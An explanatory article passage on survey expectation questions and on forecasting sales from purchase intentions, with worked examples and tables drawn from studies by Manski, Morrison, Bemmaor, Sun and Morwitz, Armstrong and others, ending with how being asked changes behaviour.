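Some surveys add "uncertain" to yes and no, as the Census Bureau did when it asked women whether they expected to have more children. Manski thought the extra answer useful only if all women switch from no to "uncertain" at the same probability of a birth, and from "uncertain" to yes at the same higher probability. If one woman says "uncertain" at 30 per cent and another says no, the forecaster has two unmeasured cutoffs for each woman instead of one.

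### Intentions and forced choices

A perfectly rational respondent can answer a forced-choice question differently from an intention question. Manski imagined a poll taken a week before an election, with one candidate due to have a medical examination the day after the poll. A voter prefers this candidate if he is healthy, and his rival if he turns out to be severely ill.

Some invented numbers make the difference clear. Suppose that the candidate has a 60 per cent chance of being healthy. If he is healthy, the voter regards his election as 1 point better than his rival's, and if he is ill, as 3 points worse. When a pollster asks whom she expects to vote for, she names the candidate, because there is a 60 per cent chance that she will. When the pollster asks whom she would vote for if the election were held today, she has to decide without the medical report. On average the candidate's election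 would then be worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

points more than his rival's, so she names the rival. Both of her answers are honest.

In general, the intention answer depends on the median difference in value between the two candidates (+1 here), and the forced-choice answer depends on the mean difference (−0.6 here). The answers disagree whenever the median and the mean have opposite signs. Manski concluded that intention questions are better for predicting behaviour, because the forecaster does not have to know how the voter makes up her mind. To use a forced-choice answer, the forecaster would need to know how her median relates to her mean, and even then would learn no more than from the intention answer.

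### Whether people answer

Economists began to collect percent-chance answers systematically only in the early 1990s, a quarter-century after Juster published his scale. Manski recalls that many researchers told him people would either refuse to answer or say only 0, 50 or 100.

Few people refused to answer percent-chance questions when Dominitz and Manski (1996), in *Perceptions of Economic Insecurity*, asked people in the American labour force for their chances of losing their jobs, being without health insurance and being burgled. Of 2,102 people, 2,060 answered all the questions that applied to them. The survey reached only slightly more than half of the households it tried, but any telephone survey has that problem, whatever the questions.

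Income was harder, because one percentage cannot describe a range of possible incomes. In Dominitz and Manski (1994), *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, interviewers first asked for the lowest and highest household income the respondent thought possible in the next year. A computer then selected four amounts in that region, and the interviewer asked for the chance that income would be below each one. The opening questions were also meant to keep the first amount the interviewer mentioned from influencing the answers. About 70 per cent of respondents gave usable answers to the whole series. Only 63 per cent answered the ordinary questions about their household's income in the past year, so people who didn't answer were probably put off more by being asked about money than by being asked for percentages.

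People are more likely to leave a question blank when its subject is remote from their own lives. In *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018) analysed answers from seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans, between 2002 and 2014. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people asked about losing their jobs gave no answer, compared with about 4 per cent of those asked about living to 75 and 16 per cent of those asked whether shares in a mutual fund would go up.

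### How accurate the answers are

In 1994 and 1995 the Survey of Economic Expectations questioned two separate samples of about 1,000 people in the labour force. Manski's 2004 review compares the average chances the first sample gave with what people in the second sample said had happened to them since the first survey.

| Event | Men: expected | Men: happened | Women: expected | Women: happened |
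|---|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 15% | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| Job loss | 15% | 18% | 21% | 18% |
| Burglary | 16% | 5% | 17% | 3% |

People judged insurance and employment well, though the follow-up question about jobs was looser because it asked whether the person had been out of work and looking for a job at any time in the year. They overestimated burglary by a factor of three to six. Insurance may have been the easiest of the three to judge, because people know whether they are covered now and for most that will be the same a year later.

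Dominitz tested Americans' predictions of their weekly earnings by interviewing them again a year later. If their answers had been accurate, a tenth of them would have earned less than the amount they had given themselves a 10 per cent chance of falling below, and likewise for the other percentages. The predictions matched the outcomes reasonably well, but people had been too optimistic and too certain. The Dutch households had been too pessimistic, so a forecaster cannot lower people's answers on the assumption that they are too optimistic about money.

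Older people's estimates of their own survival have been fairly accurate. In 1992, people aged 51 to 61 in the Health and Retirement Study estimated their chances of living to 75 and 85, and their average answers were close to the rates in official life tables. Those who died within the next two years had also given themselves a lower chance of reaching 75, at 45 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent among the survivors. Teenagers' estimates were far less accurate. In a 1997 survey, Americans aged 15 and 16 gave themselves a 20 per cent chance, on average, of dying before they were 20, while the historical rate was 0.4 per cent. Yet the same teenagers gave mostly sensible answers about finishing school, having children and being arrested.

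The best recent evidence comes from surveys that researchers can link to government records, which do not depend on people's own accounts of what happened. For *Subjective Earnings Risk* (2025), Caplin, Gregory and colleagues asked 10,945 employed Danes in January 2021 about the coming year. On average, respondents gave themselves an 83 per cent chance of staying with their employer, an 11 per cent chance of quitting and a 6 per cent chance of being laid off. These averages were very close to the rates at which people left their jobs in the official registers, even within separate age groups. Expected earnings growth also matched actual growth.

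The range of earnings growth that each Dane thought likely was between two and six times narrower than the range estimated from the register records of similar workers. Caplin and colleagues conclude that people know things about their own prospects that are not in the records. Manski had likewise assumed that respondents know more than the researcher. Overconfidence of the kind Dominitz found could also make the ranges too narrow, but expected earnings growth closely matched actual growth, which gives some support to the idea that people do know more.

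In *Job Loss Expectations, Durable Consumption and Household Finances*, Pettinicchi and Vellekoop (2019) likewise linked survey answers to official records. They found that workers predicted job loss quite well, especially job loss followed by unemployment. Workers who thought they might lose their jobs bought cheaper cars, so the percentages seem to reflect beliefs that people act on.

Predicting when the risk will rise or fall is a different skill. Du, Monninger and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Unemployment Risks over Business Cycles*, used statistical methods to extend the New York Federal Reserve's survey of American expectations back to 1978. They compared the resulting series with forecasts of the actual risk that used only information available at the time, and found that people's expectations of losing or finding a job adjusted slowly when the real risk changed. A worker may therefore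 know that her job is less safe than her neighbour's, while both of them are late to notice a recession. Expectations can also run ahead of events. Quartz (2026) reported from the same survey that fear of unemployment had risen among educated, higher-income Americans, and that white-collar workers' concern was outpacing actual layoffs.

### Rounding and the heap at 50

The sceptics' other prediction, that people would say only 0, 50 or 100, was also mostly wrong. In each wave of the Health and Retirement Study, only 4 to 6 per cent of respondents used just those three numbers. But nearly everyone rounds, typically to multiples of 5 or 10, and gives finer answers, such as 1, 2 or 98, only near the ends of the scale. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends than in the middle, while only 5 per cent did the reverse. These rounding habits are fairly stable. When Giustinelli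 and colleagues sorted people into seven groups by how coarsely they answered, about 80 per cent were in the same or an adjacent group two years later.

Because the habit is stable, a researcher can estimate how much a particular person rounds. Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed this in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), and Giustinelli and colleagues refined the method by treating the middle and the ends of the scale separately. If someone answers four questions about money with 5, 85, 30 and 60, the researcher would assume that this person rounds to the nearest 5 near the ends and to the nearest 10 in the middle, and would replace the 30 with a range from 25 to 35. If a whole sample rounded to the nearest 10, the average would be uncertain by up to 5 points in either direction, a 10-point range compared with the 50-point range from yes-or-no answers. Most of the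 rounding errors would probably cancel out, which would make the actual error smaller.

The large number of people who say 50 is harder to deal with. Gouret (2015) describes researchers as embarrassed by it. In the Health and Retirement Study, 50 made up 5 per cent of answers about leaving any inheritance, 13 per cent of those about losing a job, 22 per cent of those about living to 75 and 25 per cent of those about mutual funds. Some of these people must have thought their chances were even, but the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin suggested that others say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea.

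If some people answer 50 per cent because they don't know, the average will be wrong whenever the true chance is far from 50 per cent. Suppose everyone in a sample has a 5 per cent chance of being burgled, and 90 per cent of them say so, while the other 10 per cent say 50. The average answer will be 9.5 per cent, almost double the true rate.

Answers may lean towards the middle even when people do not say exactly 50. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) describes this as a common finding, with respondents overstating the chances of unlikely events and understating those of likely ones. In an experiment by Enke and Graeber that the paper cites, the tendency was strongest among people who were least sure of their answers. This would help explain the burglary figures and the teenagers' fear of death. But it doesn't fit Juster's households, whose stated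 chances of buying a car were already too low. Lowering their low answers further to correct for the tendency would have made the forecast worse.

Some economists have used rounding as a sign that people are uncertain. In *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, Dovern and Glas (2025) analysed replies to the German central bank's July 2024 household survey, which asked people why they had rounded their inflation forecasts. Respondents had to divide 100 per cent among several possible ranges of inflation, and 92 per cent of the households used only multiples of five. When asked for the main reason, 41 per cent said that the round numbers were what they actually expected, and 24 per cent said that they had wanted to keep the answer simple. Only 14 per cent said they were uncertain, and their forecasts were no more spread out than anyone else's. People may not know exactly why they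 round, but these results are a reason not to treat every round number as a sign of uncertainty.

### Whether people can reason in probabilities

The most basic objection to percent-chance questions is that people do not think in numbers. The psychologist Alf Zimmer argued in the 1980s that people process uncertainty in words, and that surveys should therefore ask for words. Later experiments partly supported this, finding that most people preferred to express their own beliefs verbally, although they liked to receive other people's as numbers. But nearly all were willing to give numbers if the situation called for it, and Manski argued that willingness and ability matter more to a survey than preference.

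Opponents also cited the experiments of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people made systematic mistakes when they combined new evidence with what they already knew. Manski replied that these mistakes are evidence against assuming that people know their true chances, not against asking for percentages. Tversky and Kahneman could detect the mistakes only because they had asked for numbers. A vague verbal answer might have hidden the same error. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues later found that people reason much better when they read "30 out of 10,000 cases" than when they read ".3 percent of cases". This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from how researchers present the numbers.

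Manski conceded that answering in percentages doesn't prove that people think in percentages, since the same people will also answer verbal questions. The evidence that their percentage answers are meaningful is indirect. When the University of Michigan's consumer survey asked people twice, six months apart, for the chance that a mutual fund would gain value, those who answered 10 points higher than others the first time answered about 4 points higher the second time, which pure guesswork would not produce. In the German survey, fewer than 4 per cent of those who explained their rounding said they rounded because they were unfamiliar with probability.

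A recent experiment gives the objection more support. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) compares people's numerical probabilities with their grades of how strongly they disbelieved each possibility or how much it would surprise them. In one condition, 56 per cent of participants' grades agreed with the objective probabilities, compared with 31 per cent of their numerical estimates. In the other, the figures were 58 and 34 per cent. Some people evidently know more about the odds than their percentages show. But a forecaster cannot average degrees of surprise to get an expected number of buyers, and would first have to convert the grades using rates from past cases, as with any verbal answer.

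Manski suggested letting people answer with a range if they wished. Someone with no idea could say "0 to 100 per cent", and someone with a vague idea could say "30 to 70", so anyone who still answered 50 would presumably mean an even chance. The forecast would then be a range as well. If half the sample said exactly 60 per cent and the other half said 30 to 70, the average chance would be between 45 and 65 per cent.

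## Turning purchase intentions into sales forecasts

A forecaster can correct new survey answers by using an earlier survey that recorded both what people said they would buy and what they bought. Market researchers do this by subtracting the earlier bias, applying a conversion rate to each answer, or fitting a statistical model of how the errors arise. Each method assumes that some feature of the errors stays the same from one survey to the next.

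### Subtracting the bias

The simplest correction needs two figures from the earlier period: the average stated intention, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of people who bought. The difference between them is the bias. Armstrong and colleagues give the forecast as

share of buyers this year = average intention this year − last year's bias.

In the car survey that Sun and Morwitz analysed, 9.87 per cent of American households sampled in late 1988 said they intended to buy a car within 12 months, and 5.01 per cent did. Intentions therefore overstated purchases by 4.86 points. A year later, 9.54 per cent of a sample of 1,000 households intended to buy a car. Subtracting that bias gives a forecast of 4.68 per cent, and 5.13 per cent actually bought one. The forecast was 0.45 points too low, which is less than the typical sampling error of 0.7 points for a sample of that size.

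This method can use total sales figures, so interviewers don't have to go back to the same people. It assumes that the gap between intentions and purchases stays the same in percentage points, so each additional yes means one additional buyer. This assumption matters little when intentions barely change, as in 1989, but a great deal when they jump.

### Conversion rates

A forecaster who has followed up the respondents can calculate a purchase rate for each answer and apply it to the new survey. Suppose that last year 10 per cent of households said they would buy and 6 per cent bought, with purchase rates of 42 per cent among intenders and 2 per cent among non-intenders. This year 20 per cent say they will buy. Subtracting last year's bias of 4 points gives a forecast of 16 per cent. The conversion rates give

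0.20 × 42 + 0.80 × 2 = 10 per cent.

The forecasts differ because a household that changes its answer from no to yes now adds 0.4 buyers instead of one.

Forecasters who use conversion rates can account for changes in how many people give each answer, but they have to assume that people who give the same answer will buy at the same rate as before. In Juster's data, looser question wording led less likely buyers to say they intended to buy, which lowered the purchase rate among intenders. A rise in optimism could have the same effect, and last year's purchase rate of 42 per cent would then be too high for this year's intenders.

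The forecaster also has to decide how many purchase rates to use. Separate rates for "definitely", "probably" and "might" keep more of the information in the answers, but each is estimated from fewer people. If 30 people gave an answer and 40 per cent of them bought, the standard error of that rate is about 9 percentage points. The marketing researchers Vicki Morwitz and David Schmittlein found in 1992 that one rate for all intenders and another for all non-intenders could give better forecasts than a separate rate for every answer.

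One industry rule of thumb for new products, attributed to the forecasting service ACNielsen BASES, is that 75 per cent of people who choose the "top box", the most positive answer on the scale, will buy. If 120 out of 1,000 people say they will "definitely" buy, the rule predicts 90 buyers. It leaves out any buyers among the other 880 people. If 700 of them each had a 3 per cent chance of buying, they would add about 21 buyers.

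According to Needel's trade commentary *When Forecasts Go Wrong*, BASES often quotes errors of no more than 20 per cent in 80 per cent of its forecasts. By that standard, a forecast of 100,000 units would mean sales of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 four times out of five. The figure is the company's own, and the forecasts use more than the intention question, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the 75 per cent rule is.

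Sometimes nobody can measure the conversion rate. *How Purchase Probability Scales Can Shed Light on Consumer Purchase Intentions* (Landslide, 2019) describes how experts in trademark and false advertising lawsuits use purchase scales to estimate whether consumers would have bought the product at issue. If the question is what people would have bought had an advertisement been truthful, there are no later purchases to check the answers against.

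### Morrison's model of the error

Conversion rates correct the answers without explaining why they are wrong. In 1979 the marketing scholar Donald Morrison proposed a model with three sources of error: people report their intentions imprecisely, their true intentions change after the survey, and the answers are too high or too low overall.

To model imprecise reporting, Morrison assumed that each person has a true intention, which is a chance of buying between 0 and 1. The answer scatters around it like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. A scale from 0 to 10 corresponds to ten tosses, so someone with a true intention of .3 will most often answer 3, but may well answer 2 or 4. True intentions vary across the population according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). If a person's stated intention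 is *s*, the best estimate of the true one is

(*a* + *ns*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Take *a* = 1, *b* = 9 and *n* = 10, so that the average true intention is .1. For a person who states .8, the estimate is

(1 + 10 × 0.8) / (1 + 9 + 10) = 9/20 = .45.

The formula pulls each answer towards the population average, in this case exactly halfway. It does so because few people in this population have a chance as high as .8, so an answer of 8 is more likely to come from someone with a lower chance who answered too high than from someone with a higher chance who answered too low. For the same reason, a person who says 0 gets an estimate of .05. The more people differ from one another, the smaller *a* + *b* becomes and the more weight the formula gives to each person's own answer.

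One way to test the model is to ask people the same question twice. With the numbers above, it predicts a correlation of .5 between the first and second answers. Kalwani and Silk (1982), in *On the Reliability and Predictive Validity of Purchase Intention Measures*, ran a small test of this kind in which people rated ideas for new products on a seven-point scale. The answers were about as consistent as the model predicted.

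Morrison dealt with changes after the survey by giving everyone the same probability of losing their old intention and drawing a new one at random from the population. If that probability is .2, the person who stated .8 now has an expected chance of

0.8 × .45 + 0.2 × .1 = .38.

Finally, the forecaster subtracts a constant for the bias in the answers as a whole.

The first two steps lower the high answers and raise the low ones by amounts that cancel out, so neither changes the population average. For total sales, the forecast from Morrison's model is therefore the average intention minus the bias. Morrison meant the model as a description, and Armstrong and colleagues used this formula when they turned it into a forecasting method. The rest of the model is needed only to estimate how likely people who gave a particular answer are to buy.

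The model also implies that the purchase rate rises in a straight line with stated intention. Kalwani and Silk reanalysed several datasets and found this pattern for durable goods such as cars and appliances. For brands of packaged goods, the slope changed at a threshold level of stated intention. They suspected that the answers about packaged goods contained a different kind of systematic error, which a single constant could not remove.

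### Bemmaor's extension

Morrison assumed that intenders and non-intenders are equally likely to change their intentions, but there is no reason why they should be. Bemmaor (1995), in *Predicting behavior from intention-to-buy measures*, therefore gave intenders and non-intenders different probabilities of switching to a new true intention after the survey. Let *m* be the average true intention, *ρ*<sub>I</sub> and *ρ*<sub>N</sub> the switching probabilities of intenders and non-intenders, and *d* the dispersion of true intentions. The dispersion is 0 if everyone has the same intention and 1 if everyone is certain either to buy or not to buy. The expected share of buyers is then

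*m* [1 + (*ρ*<sub>N</sub> − *ρ*<sub>I</sub>) × *d* × (1 − *m*)].

In the population above, *m* is .1 and *d* is 1/11. If half the non-intenders and a fifth of the intenders switch, the forecast rises only from 10 to about 10.2 per cent. In a more divided population with the same average, where *d* is 1/2, it rises to 11.4 per cent. The difference in switching rates matters more there because people who switch tend to move further.

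A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the formula also limits how far the forecast can move. The share of buyers must lie between 9.2 and 10.8 per cent in the first population, and between 5.5 and 14.5 per cent in the more divided one. If 10 per cent of people said yes, Manski's bounds would run from 5 to 55 per cent. Bemmaor's are narrower because he assumed a particular shape for the distribution of intentions, whereas Manski assumed nothing about it. If Bemmaor's assumption is wrong, purchases can fall outside his range. He found that the actual proportion of buyers was consistent with the bounds in several data sets, and Armstrong and colleagues note that this was true of many existing consumer products.

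Armstrong and colleagues used the model for forecasting by estimating the switching probabilities from the previous period's conversion rates. The forecast therefore assumes that people will drop or form purchase plans at the same rates as last time, which would not hold if a shock affected many people at once.

### Which intenders buy

The methods so far treat everyone who gave the same answer alike. Morwitz and Schmittlein instead grouped respondents by demographics and calculated separate conversion rates for each group. This improved their sales forecasts for durable goods. The best forecasts came from statistical methods that chose groups by how well they separated buyers from non-buyers, rather than methods that grouped similar households.

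Segmenting changes a forecast of total sales only if the mix of people behind an answer changes. Suppose that half of last year's 100 intenders were well-off households, of which 60 per cent bought, and half were poorer households, of which 20 per cent bought. The overall rate was 40 per cent. If 80 of this year's 100 intenders are well off, the overall rate still predicts 40 buyers, but the separate rates predict

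80 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.2 = 52.

If the mix had stayed the same, both methods would have predicted 40. Separate rates would still help a seller decide which intenders to approach.

The online textbook chapter *Surveys and Experiments* attributes the improvement to deliberate planners carrying out their intentions more reliably than people who are impulsive or short of money. That is plausible, but demographic groups are at best a rough guide to who plans. Attitudes may distinguish buyers more directly. *Managerial implications of predicting purchase behavior from purchase intentions* (Newberry, Klemz and Boshoff, 2003) studied restaurant customers who all expressed a strong intention to buy. Those who bought had distinctly different attitudes from those who did not, so a manager who relied on intentions alone could have misjudged what buyers wanted.

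### Modelling bias and change together

Sun and Morwitz treated each household as its own segment and estimated a separate probability of buying for each. In their model, a household's characteristics, such as income and occupation, determine its true intention. Some respondents also have a second answer in mind that is unrelated to their true intention, perhaps because it sounds good or takes less thought. They report the higher of the two, so the model can account for overstated intentions but not understated ones. The model also allows for changes in circumstances after the survey that raise or lower the chance of buying, and for unrecorded factors that keep true intentions and purchases from being perfectly correlated.

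They fitted the model to surveys on buying cars and personal computers in the 1980s. The estimated chance of overstating an intention to buy a car within a year was about 5 per cent. For computers, it was 4 per cent for "within six months" and 13 per cent for "in seven to twelve months". Better-educated respondents were less likely to overstate their intention to buy either product. The correlation between true intentions and purchases was .74 for cars and .54 for computers, which were then new to most households.

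Sun and Morwitz could test the effect of changing circumstances only for computers, because the car survey recorded each household's characteristics just once. Households that bought a car or moved into a home of their own after the survey were slightly less likely to buy a computer, presumably because they had less money left.

They then used the model to predict purchases in the following year's samples. The table compares actual purchases over 12 months with predictions from the version of the model that assumes all respondents follow the same pattern.

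| Stated intention | People | Bought | Morrison's model | Bemmaor's model | Sun and Morwitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: yes | 95 | 42 | 38 | 52 | 43 |
| Car: no | 905 | 9 | 114 | 43 | 11 |
| Computer: within 6 months | 82 | 59 | 50 | 52 | 62 |
| Computer: in 7–12 months | 168 | 64 | 59 | 62 | 65 |
| Computer: no | 855 | 13 | 29 | 45 | 15 |

Sun and Morwitz's model made the closest predictions in every group. The older models did worst among people who had said they would not buy, where Morrison's model predicted 114 car buyers and there were only 9. The extra detail in Sun and Morwitz's model helped mainly in identifying who would buy, since simpler methods predicted total sales about as well. For computers, Morrison's model predicted 138 buyers because its errors nearly cancelled out, Sun and Morwitz's predicted 142, and 136 people bought. For cars, the simple subtraction described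 earlier gives 47 buyers, Sun and Morwitz's model predicted 54, and 51 people bought.

Sun and Morwitz also tried the model without past purchase data, as a company launching a new product would have to. They assumed that household characteristics affect intentions and purchases in the same way, that circumstances do not change, and that the correlation between intentions and purchases is .53, an average from earlier research on many kinds of behaviour. The predictions were somewhat worse but still better than those of the older models. However, they chose .53 because it predicted better than the other correlations they tried (.15, .76 and .92), a comparison a company could not make before its product went on sale.

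### When intentions predict best

How much correction the answers need depends on the product and the question. In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, a review of earlier studies, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta (1997; journal version 2007) found that intentions were more closely related to purchases for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for goods people buy often, and over short periods than over long ones. The relationship was also stronger when people were asked about a specific brand or model than about a type of product. For durable goods the correlation was .76. The average of .53 that Sun and Morwitz used comes from a different set of studies, in which correlations varied so much that the confidence limits ran from .15 to .92.

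Alexander (2008) also found a difference between existing and new products, in three field studies that compared "really new" products with improved versions of familiar ones. Consumers formed fewer long-term intentions to buy the really new products and were less likely to act on those they formed. The difference in follow-through grew with time after the survey. People who intended to buy a familiar kind of product were also more likely to have decided when and how to buy it. Applying conversion rates from established products to a really new one would therefore tend to overestimate its sales, and by more over longer periods.

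The advantage of specific questions is more surprising, since someone who wants a car can change their mind about the model and still count as a car buyer. One possible reason is that people who can name a model have already thought about the purchase. Another may be that studies of brands compare intentions across several products, some far more popular than others, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

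The wording of the question may also improve forecasts for new technology. In *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002) found that a weighted average of stated intentions, combined with other information about respondents, strongly predicted purchases. They recommended asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no, as Juster and Manski had. *Predicting consumers' trial/adoption of new technology* argues for asking people what they expect to do instead of what they intend, because expectations are more stable over time.

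van Ittersum and Feinberg (2014) asked about successively longer periods and followed people for two years to see whether and when they adopted a mobile phone technology. Their scale was right for more than 80 per cent of people and outperformed two scales that asked for a single intention. A figure like this has to be read alongside the share of people who never adopted. If 80 per cent never did, a forecaster could have reached the same score by predicting that nobody would. The comparison with the other two scales is better evidence, because all three faced the same people.

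### Whether asking improves on past sales

A correlation between intentions and purchases does not prove that a survey is worth paying for. Sales of an established product usually change little from year to year, so repeating last year's figure gives a fairly good forecast. Juster judged in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* that no one had yet shown that either buying intentions or consumer attitudes could predict purchases of durable goods consistently well.

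Sun and Morwitz did not compare their model with a forecast based on past sales, but their figures can be used to make one. Applying the previous year's purchase rates to the new samples predicts 50 car buyers and 135 computer buyers. The actual numbers were 51 and 136, so this forecast was more accurate than all three models for both products. One year is weak evidence, because chance alone would typically move the two totals by about 7 and 11. The previous year's rates also do not show which households will buy.

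Lee, Elango and Schnaars made a longer comparison in 1997, using the Conference Board's monthly survey of plans to buy cars and houses. They found that the percentage change in intentions predicted the next change in sales no better than the latest change in sales did, and they found very little reason to use buying intentions to forecast sales of existing durable goods.

Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion three years later with four sets of data.

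- In France, the national statistics institute asked between 2,190 and 2,890 people each October from the late 1970s to the late 1980s about their plans to buy a car by the end of the following year.
- The US Census Bureau's survey of 1961–65 asked between 4,000 and 12,000 people a year about buying a car in the next six months, and recorded what they had bought after twelve.
- A commercial survey of 1987–89 asked at least 124,000 American respondents in each half-year when their household would next buy a new car.
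- A company asked Americans in 1993–96 how likely they were to subscribe to a wireless telephone service within two, three, six or twelve months, with 100 respondents for each period.

For cars, the researchers had found no significant trend, so their benchmark was a forecast that the purchase rate would not change. For wireless service, where sales were growing, their benchmark added half of the past growth rate. They measured accuracy by relative absolute error, which is a method's average error, ignoring direction, divided by that of a no-change forecast. A value of .67 means the method's average error was one-third smaller than the no-change forecast's.

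| Data | Forecasts | Past sales | Rate for each answer | Rates for yes and no | Bias subtracted | Bemmaor's model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1961–65 | 4 | 1.00 | .67 | .67 | .67 | .67 | .67 |
| US cars, 1987–89 | 3 | 1.00 | .91 | .91 | .55 | .48 | .57 |
| French cars | 10 | 1.00 | .92 | .79 | .97 | .73 | .74 |
| Wireless, 2 months | 24 | .96 | .67 | .71 | .73 | .65 | .66 |
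| Wireless, 3 months | 12 | .96 | .65 | .68 | .69 | .63 | .64 |
| Wireless, 6 months | 8 | .97 | .59 | .63 | .66 | .57 | .59 |
| Wireless, 12 months | 4 | .97 | .72 | .78 | .82 | .71 | .74 |

Every method that used intentions was more accurate than extrapolating past sales in every row. The combination, a simple average of the forecasts from the different intentions methods, had errors about one-third smaller than extrapolation. Bemmaor's model was at least as accurate as the combination throughout, but the researchers had no reason to expect that beforehand, and averaging meant they didn't have to choose one method in advance. Subtracting the bias was the least consistent method, cutting the error almost in half for American cars in 1987–89 but by only 3 per cent for French cars.

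All the intentions methods also used past purchases to estimate the bias or the conversion rates, so the comparison is between past sales alone and past sales with a survey added. Where sales were steady, the improvement was modest in absolute terms. A forecast that repeated last year's French purchase rate was wrong by about 3.3 per cent of the number of buyers, and the combined forecast reduced this by roughly one percentage point. In the fast-changing wireless market, intentions reduced the error most at six months and least at twelve, although the researchers had expected them to help most over short periods.

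To find out why the two studies disagreed, Armstrong and colleagues applied each study's methods to the other's data. With their own data, intentions gave more accurate forecasts than past sales, even with Lee and colleagues' method. With the Conference Board data, past sales gave more accurate forecasts in all six series (new, used and all cars, and new, existing and all houses). The disagreement therefore came from the data, not the calculations, although Armstrong and colleagues could apply only the bias subtraction to the Conference Board data. They could not calculate conversion rates because the Board did not go back to its respondents.

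Armstrong and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the Conference Board's question, which allowed only yes, no and maybe, and in its sample of about 3,000 households a month. The sample may not have represented the country, and few of the households would have been about to buy a house. These explanations are reasonable, but the Census question of 1961–65 was not much more refined, and Armstrong and colleagues used figures in which Theil and Kosobud had already reduced its answers to yes or no.

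The Armstrong study may also have favoured intentions because its main results come from predicting purchases by the same people who had stated their intentions, whereas Lee and colleagues predicted national sales. A sample that happens to contain unusually many people about to buy a car will have more intenders and more buyers. Intentions will predict the higher purchase rate, but a forecast based on last year's sample will not, even if nothing has changed nationally.

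In the French data this effect could be large. About 20 per cent of the respondents bought a car each year. Even if the national rate had never changed, the rates in two independent samples of 2,500 people would typically have differed by about 0.9 of a percentage point, which is more than the average error of 0.66 of a point from repeating the previous year's rate. Much of what the intentions predicted may therefore have been chance differences between samples, which don't help a carmaker forecast sales.

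The American survey of 1987–89 had samples far too large for the same explanation to apply, but it provided only three forecasts. The wireless results are stronger evidence for intentions, because they held up when the researchers replaced the respondents' purchases with sales data from other sources. Wireless sales were also growing quickly, and a survey adds more when last year's sales are a poor guide to this year's. The case for paying for a survey is weaker for a mature product in a steady market.

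Companies can now check stated intentions against purchase records without relying on people's memories. In January 2026, NIQ (2026), a market research company, launched a service that measures the gap between what shoppers say and what they buy. Its announcement, which is advertising, put the resulting losses in the billions. Intentions can still be useful for forecasting when the gap is large, because a forecaster can subtract a gap that is the same every year. A company therefore needs to know how much the gap changes, and whether the corrected answers predict sales better than last year's sales do.

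## How asking about an intention changes what people do

Forecasters calculate conversion rates from people who have been interviewed, then apply them to populations made up mostly of people who have not. This can cause large errors, because asking people what they intend to do can change what they do. In a 1980 study, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49 per cent said they would. When they were later asked to volunteer, 31 per cent agreed, compared with only 4 per cent of people who had made no prediction. A researcher who followed up only the first group would have converted 49 per cent into 31 and overestimated the number of volunteers elsewhere almost eightfold. *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People if They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald, Carnot and colleagues,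 1987) describes the experiment and uses Sherman's term for such mistakes, "self-erasing" errors, in which people exaggerate what they will do and then do more of it because they have said so.

People who answer surveys may also differ from everyone else before the interview begins. *The Self-Prophecy Effect* (Greenwald, Klinger and colleagues, 1988) reports that in Seattle in 1986, 87 per cent of the registered voters who agreed to a very short telephone interview voted, compared with 48 per cent of those for whom the researchers could not find a working number. A better sample can reduce this difference, but it cannot remove the effect of the question, because everyone in the sample has answered it. To measure that effect, researchers need a comparison group of similar people who were not asked.

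### A shift and a tighter link

Asking people about an intention can make all of them more likely to act, or it can make them act more in line with what they already intended. Suppose 200 people out of 1,000 intend to buy a product. If nobody asks, 30 per cent of the intenders and 5 per cent of the others buy it. The table shows what might happen if an interviewer does ask, and what happens a year later, when 300 people intend to buy.

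| | Never asked | Asked: general shift | Asked: tighter link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase rate, intenders | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| Purchase rate, non-intenders | 5% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Buyers when 200 intend to buy | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Buyers when 300 intend to buy | 125 | 145 | 137.5 |

If the survey causes a general shift in buying, conversion rates from the surveyed group overestimate sales by 20 buyers in both years but correctly predict the increase of 25. If it instead tightens the link between intention and buying, the rates give the right total in the first year, so comparing them with national sales would reveal no error. They then predict an increase of 37.5 buyers, 50% more than the actual increase.

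Pierre Chandon, Vicki Morwitz and Werner Reinartz separated the two effects in a 2005 paper, *Do Intentions Really Predict Behavior?* They called the tighter link "self-generated validity", because the survey itself produces some of the accuracy that researchers credit to the answers. Their regression has the form

purchase = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*I* + *b*<sub>2</sub>*S* + *b*<sub>3</sub>(*I* × *S*) + error,

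where *I* is the person's latent intention, meaning the intention they held before any survey, and *S* is 1 for people who were in the survey and 0 for everyone else. If *I* is measured from the population average, *b*<sub>2</sub> is the general shift and *b*<sub>3</sub> is the extra strength of the link between intention and purchase among surveyed people. In the table, the general shift corresponds to a *b*<sub>2</sub> of .02 and a *b*<sub>3</sub> of zero. The tighter link corresponds to a *b*<sub>2</sub> of zero and a *b*<sub>3</sub> of .125.

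### Estimating the intentions of people nobody asked

A researcher cannot find out what the comparison group intends without asking, and asking would turn its members into surveyed people. Chandon and colleagues therefore first used the surveyed group to work out how stated intentions depend on facts known about everyone, such as a customer's characteristics and earlier purchases. From those facts they predicted a latent intention for each person in both groups. They then put the predicted intentions into the regression and compared how closely purchases followed them in each group.

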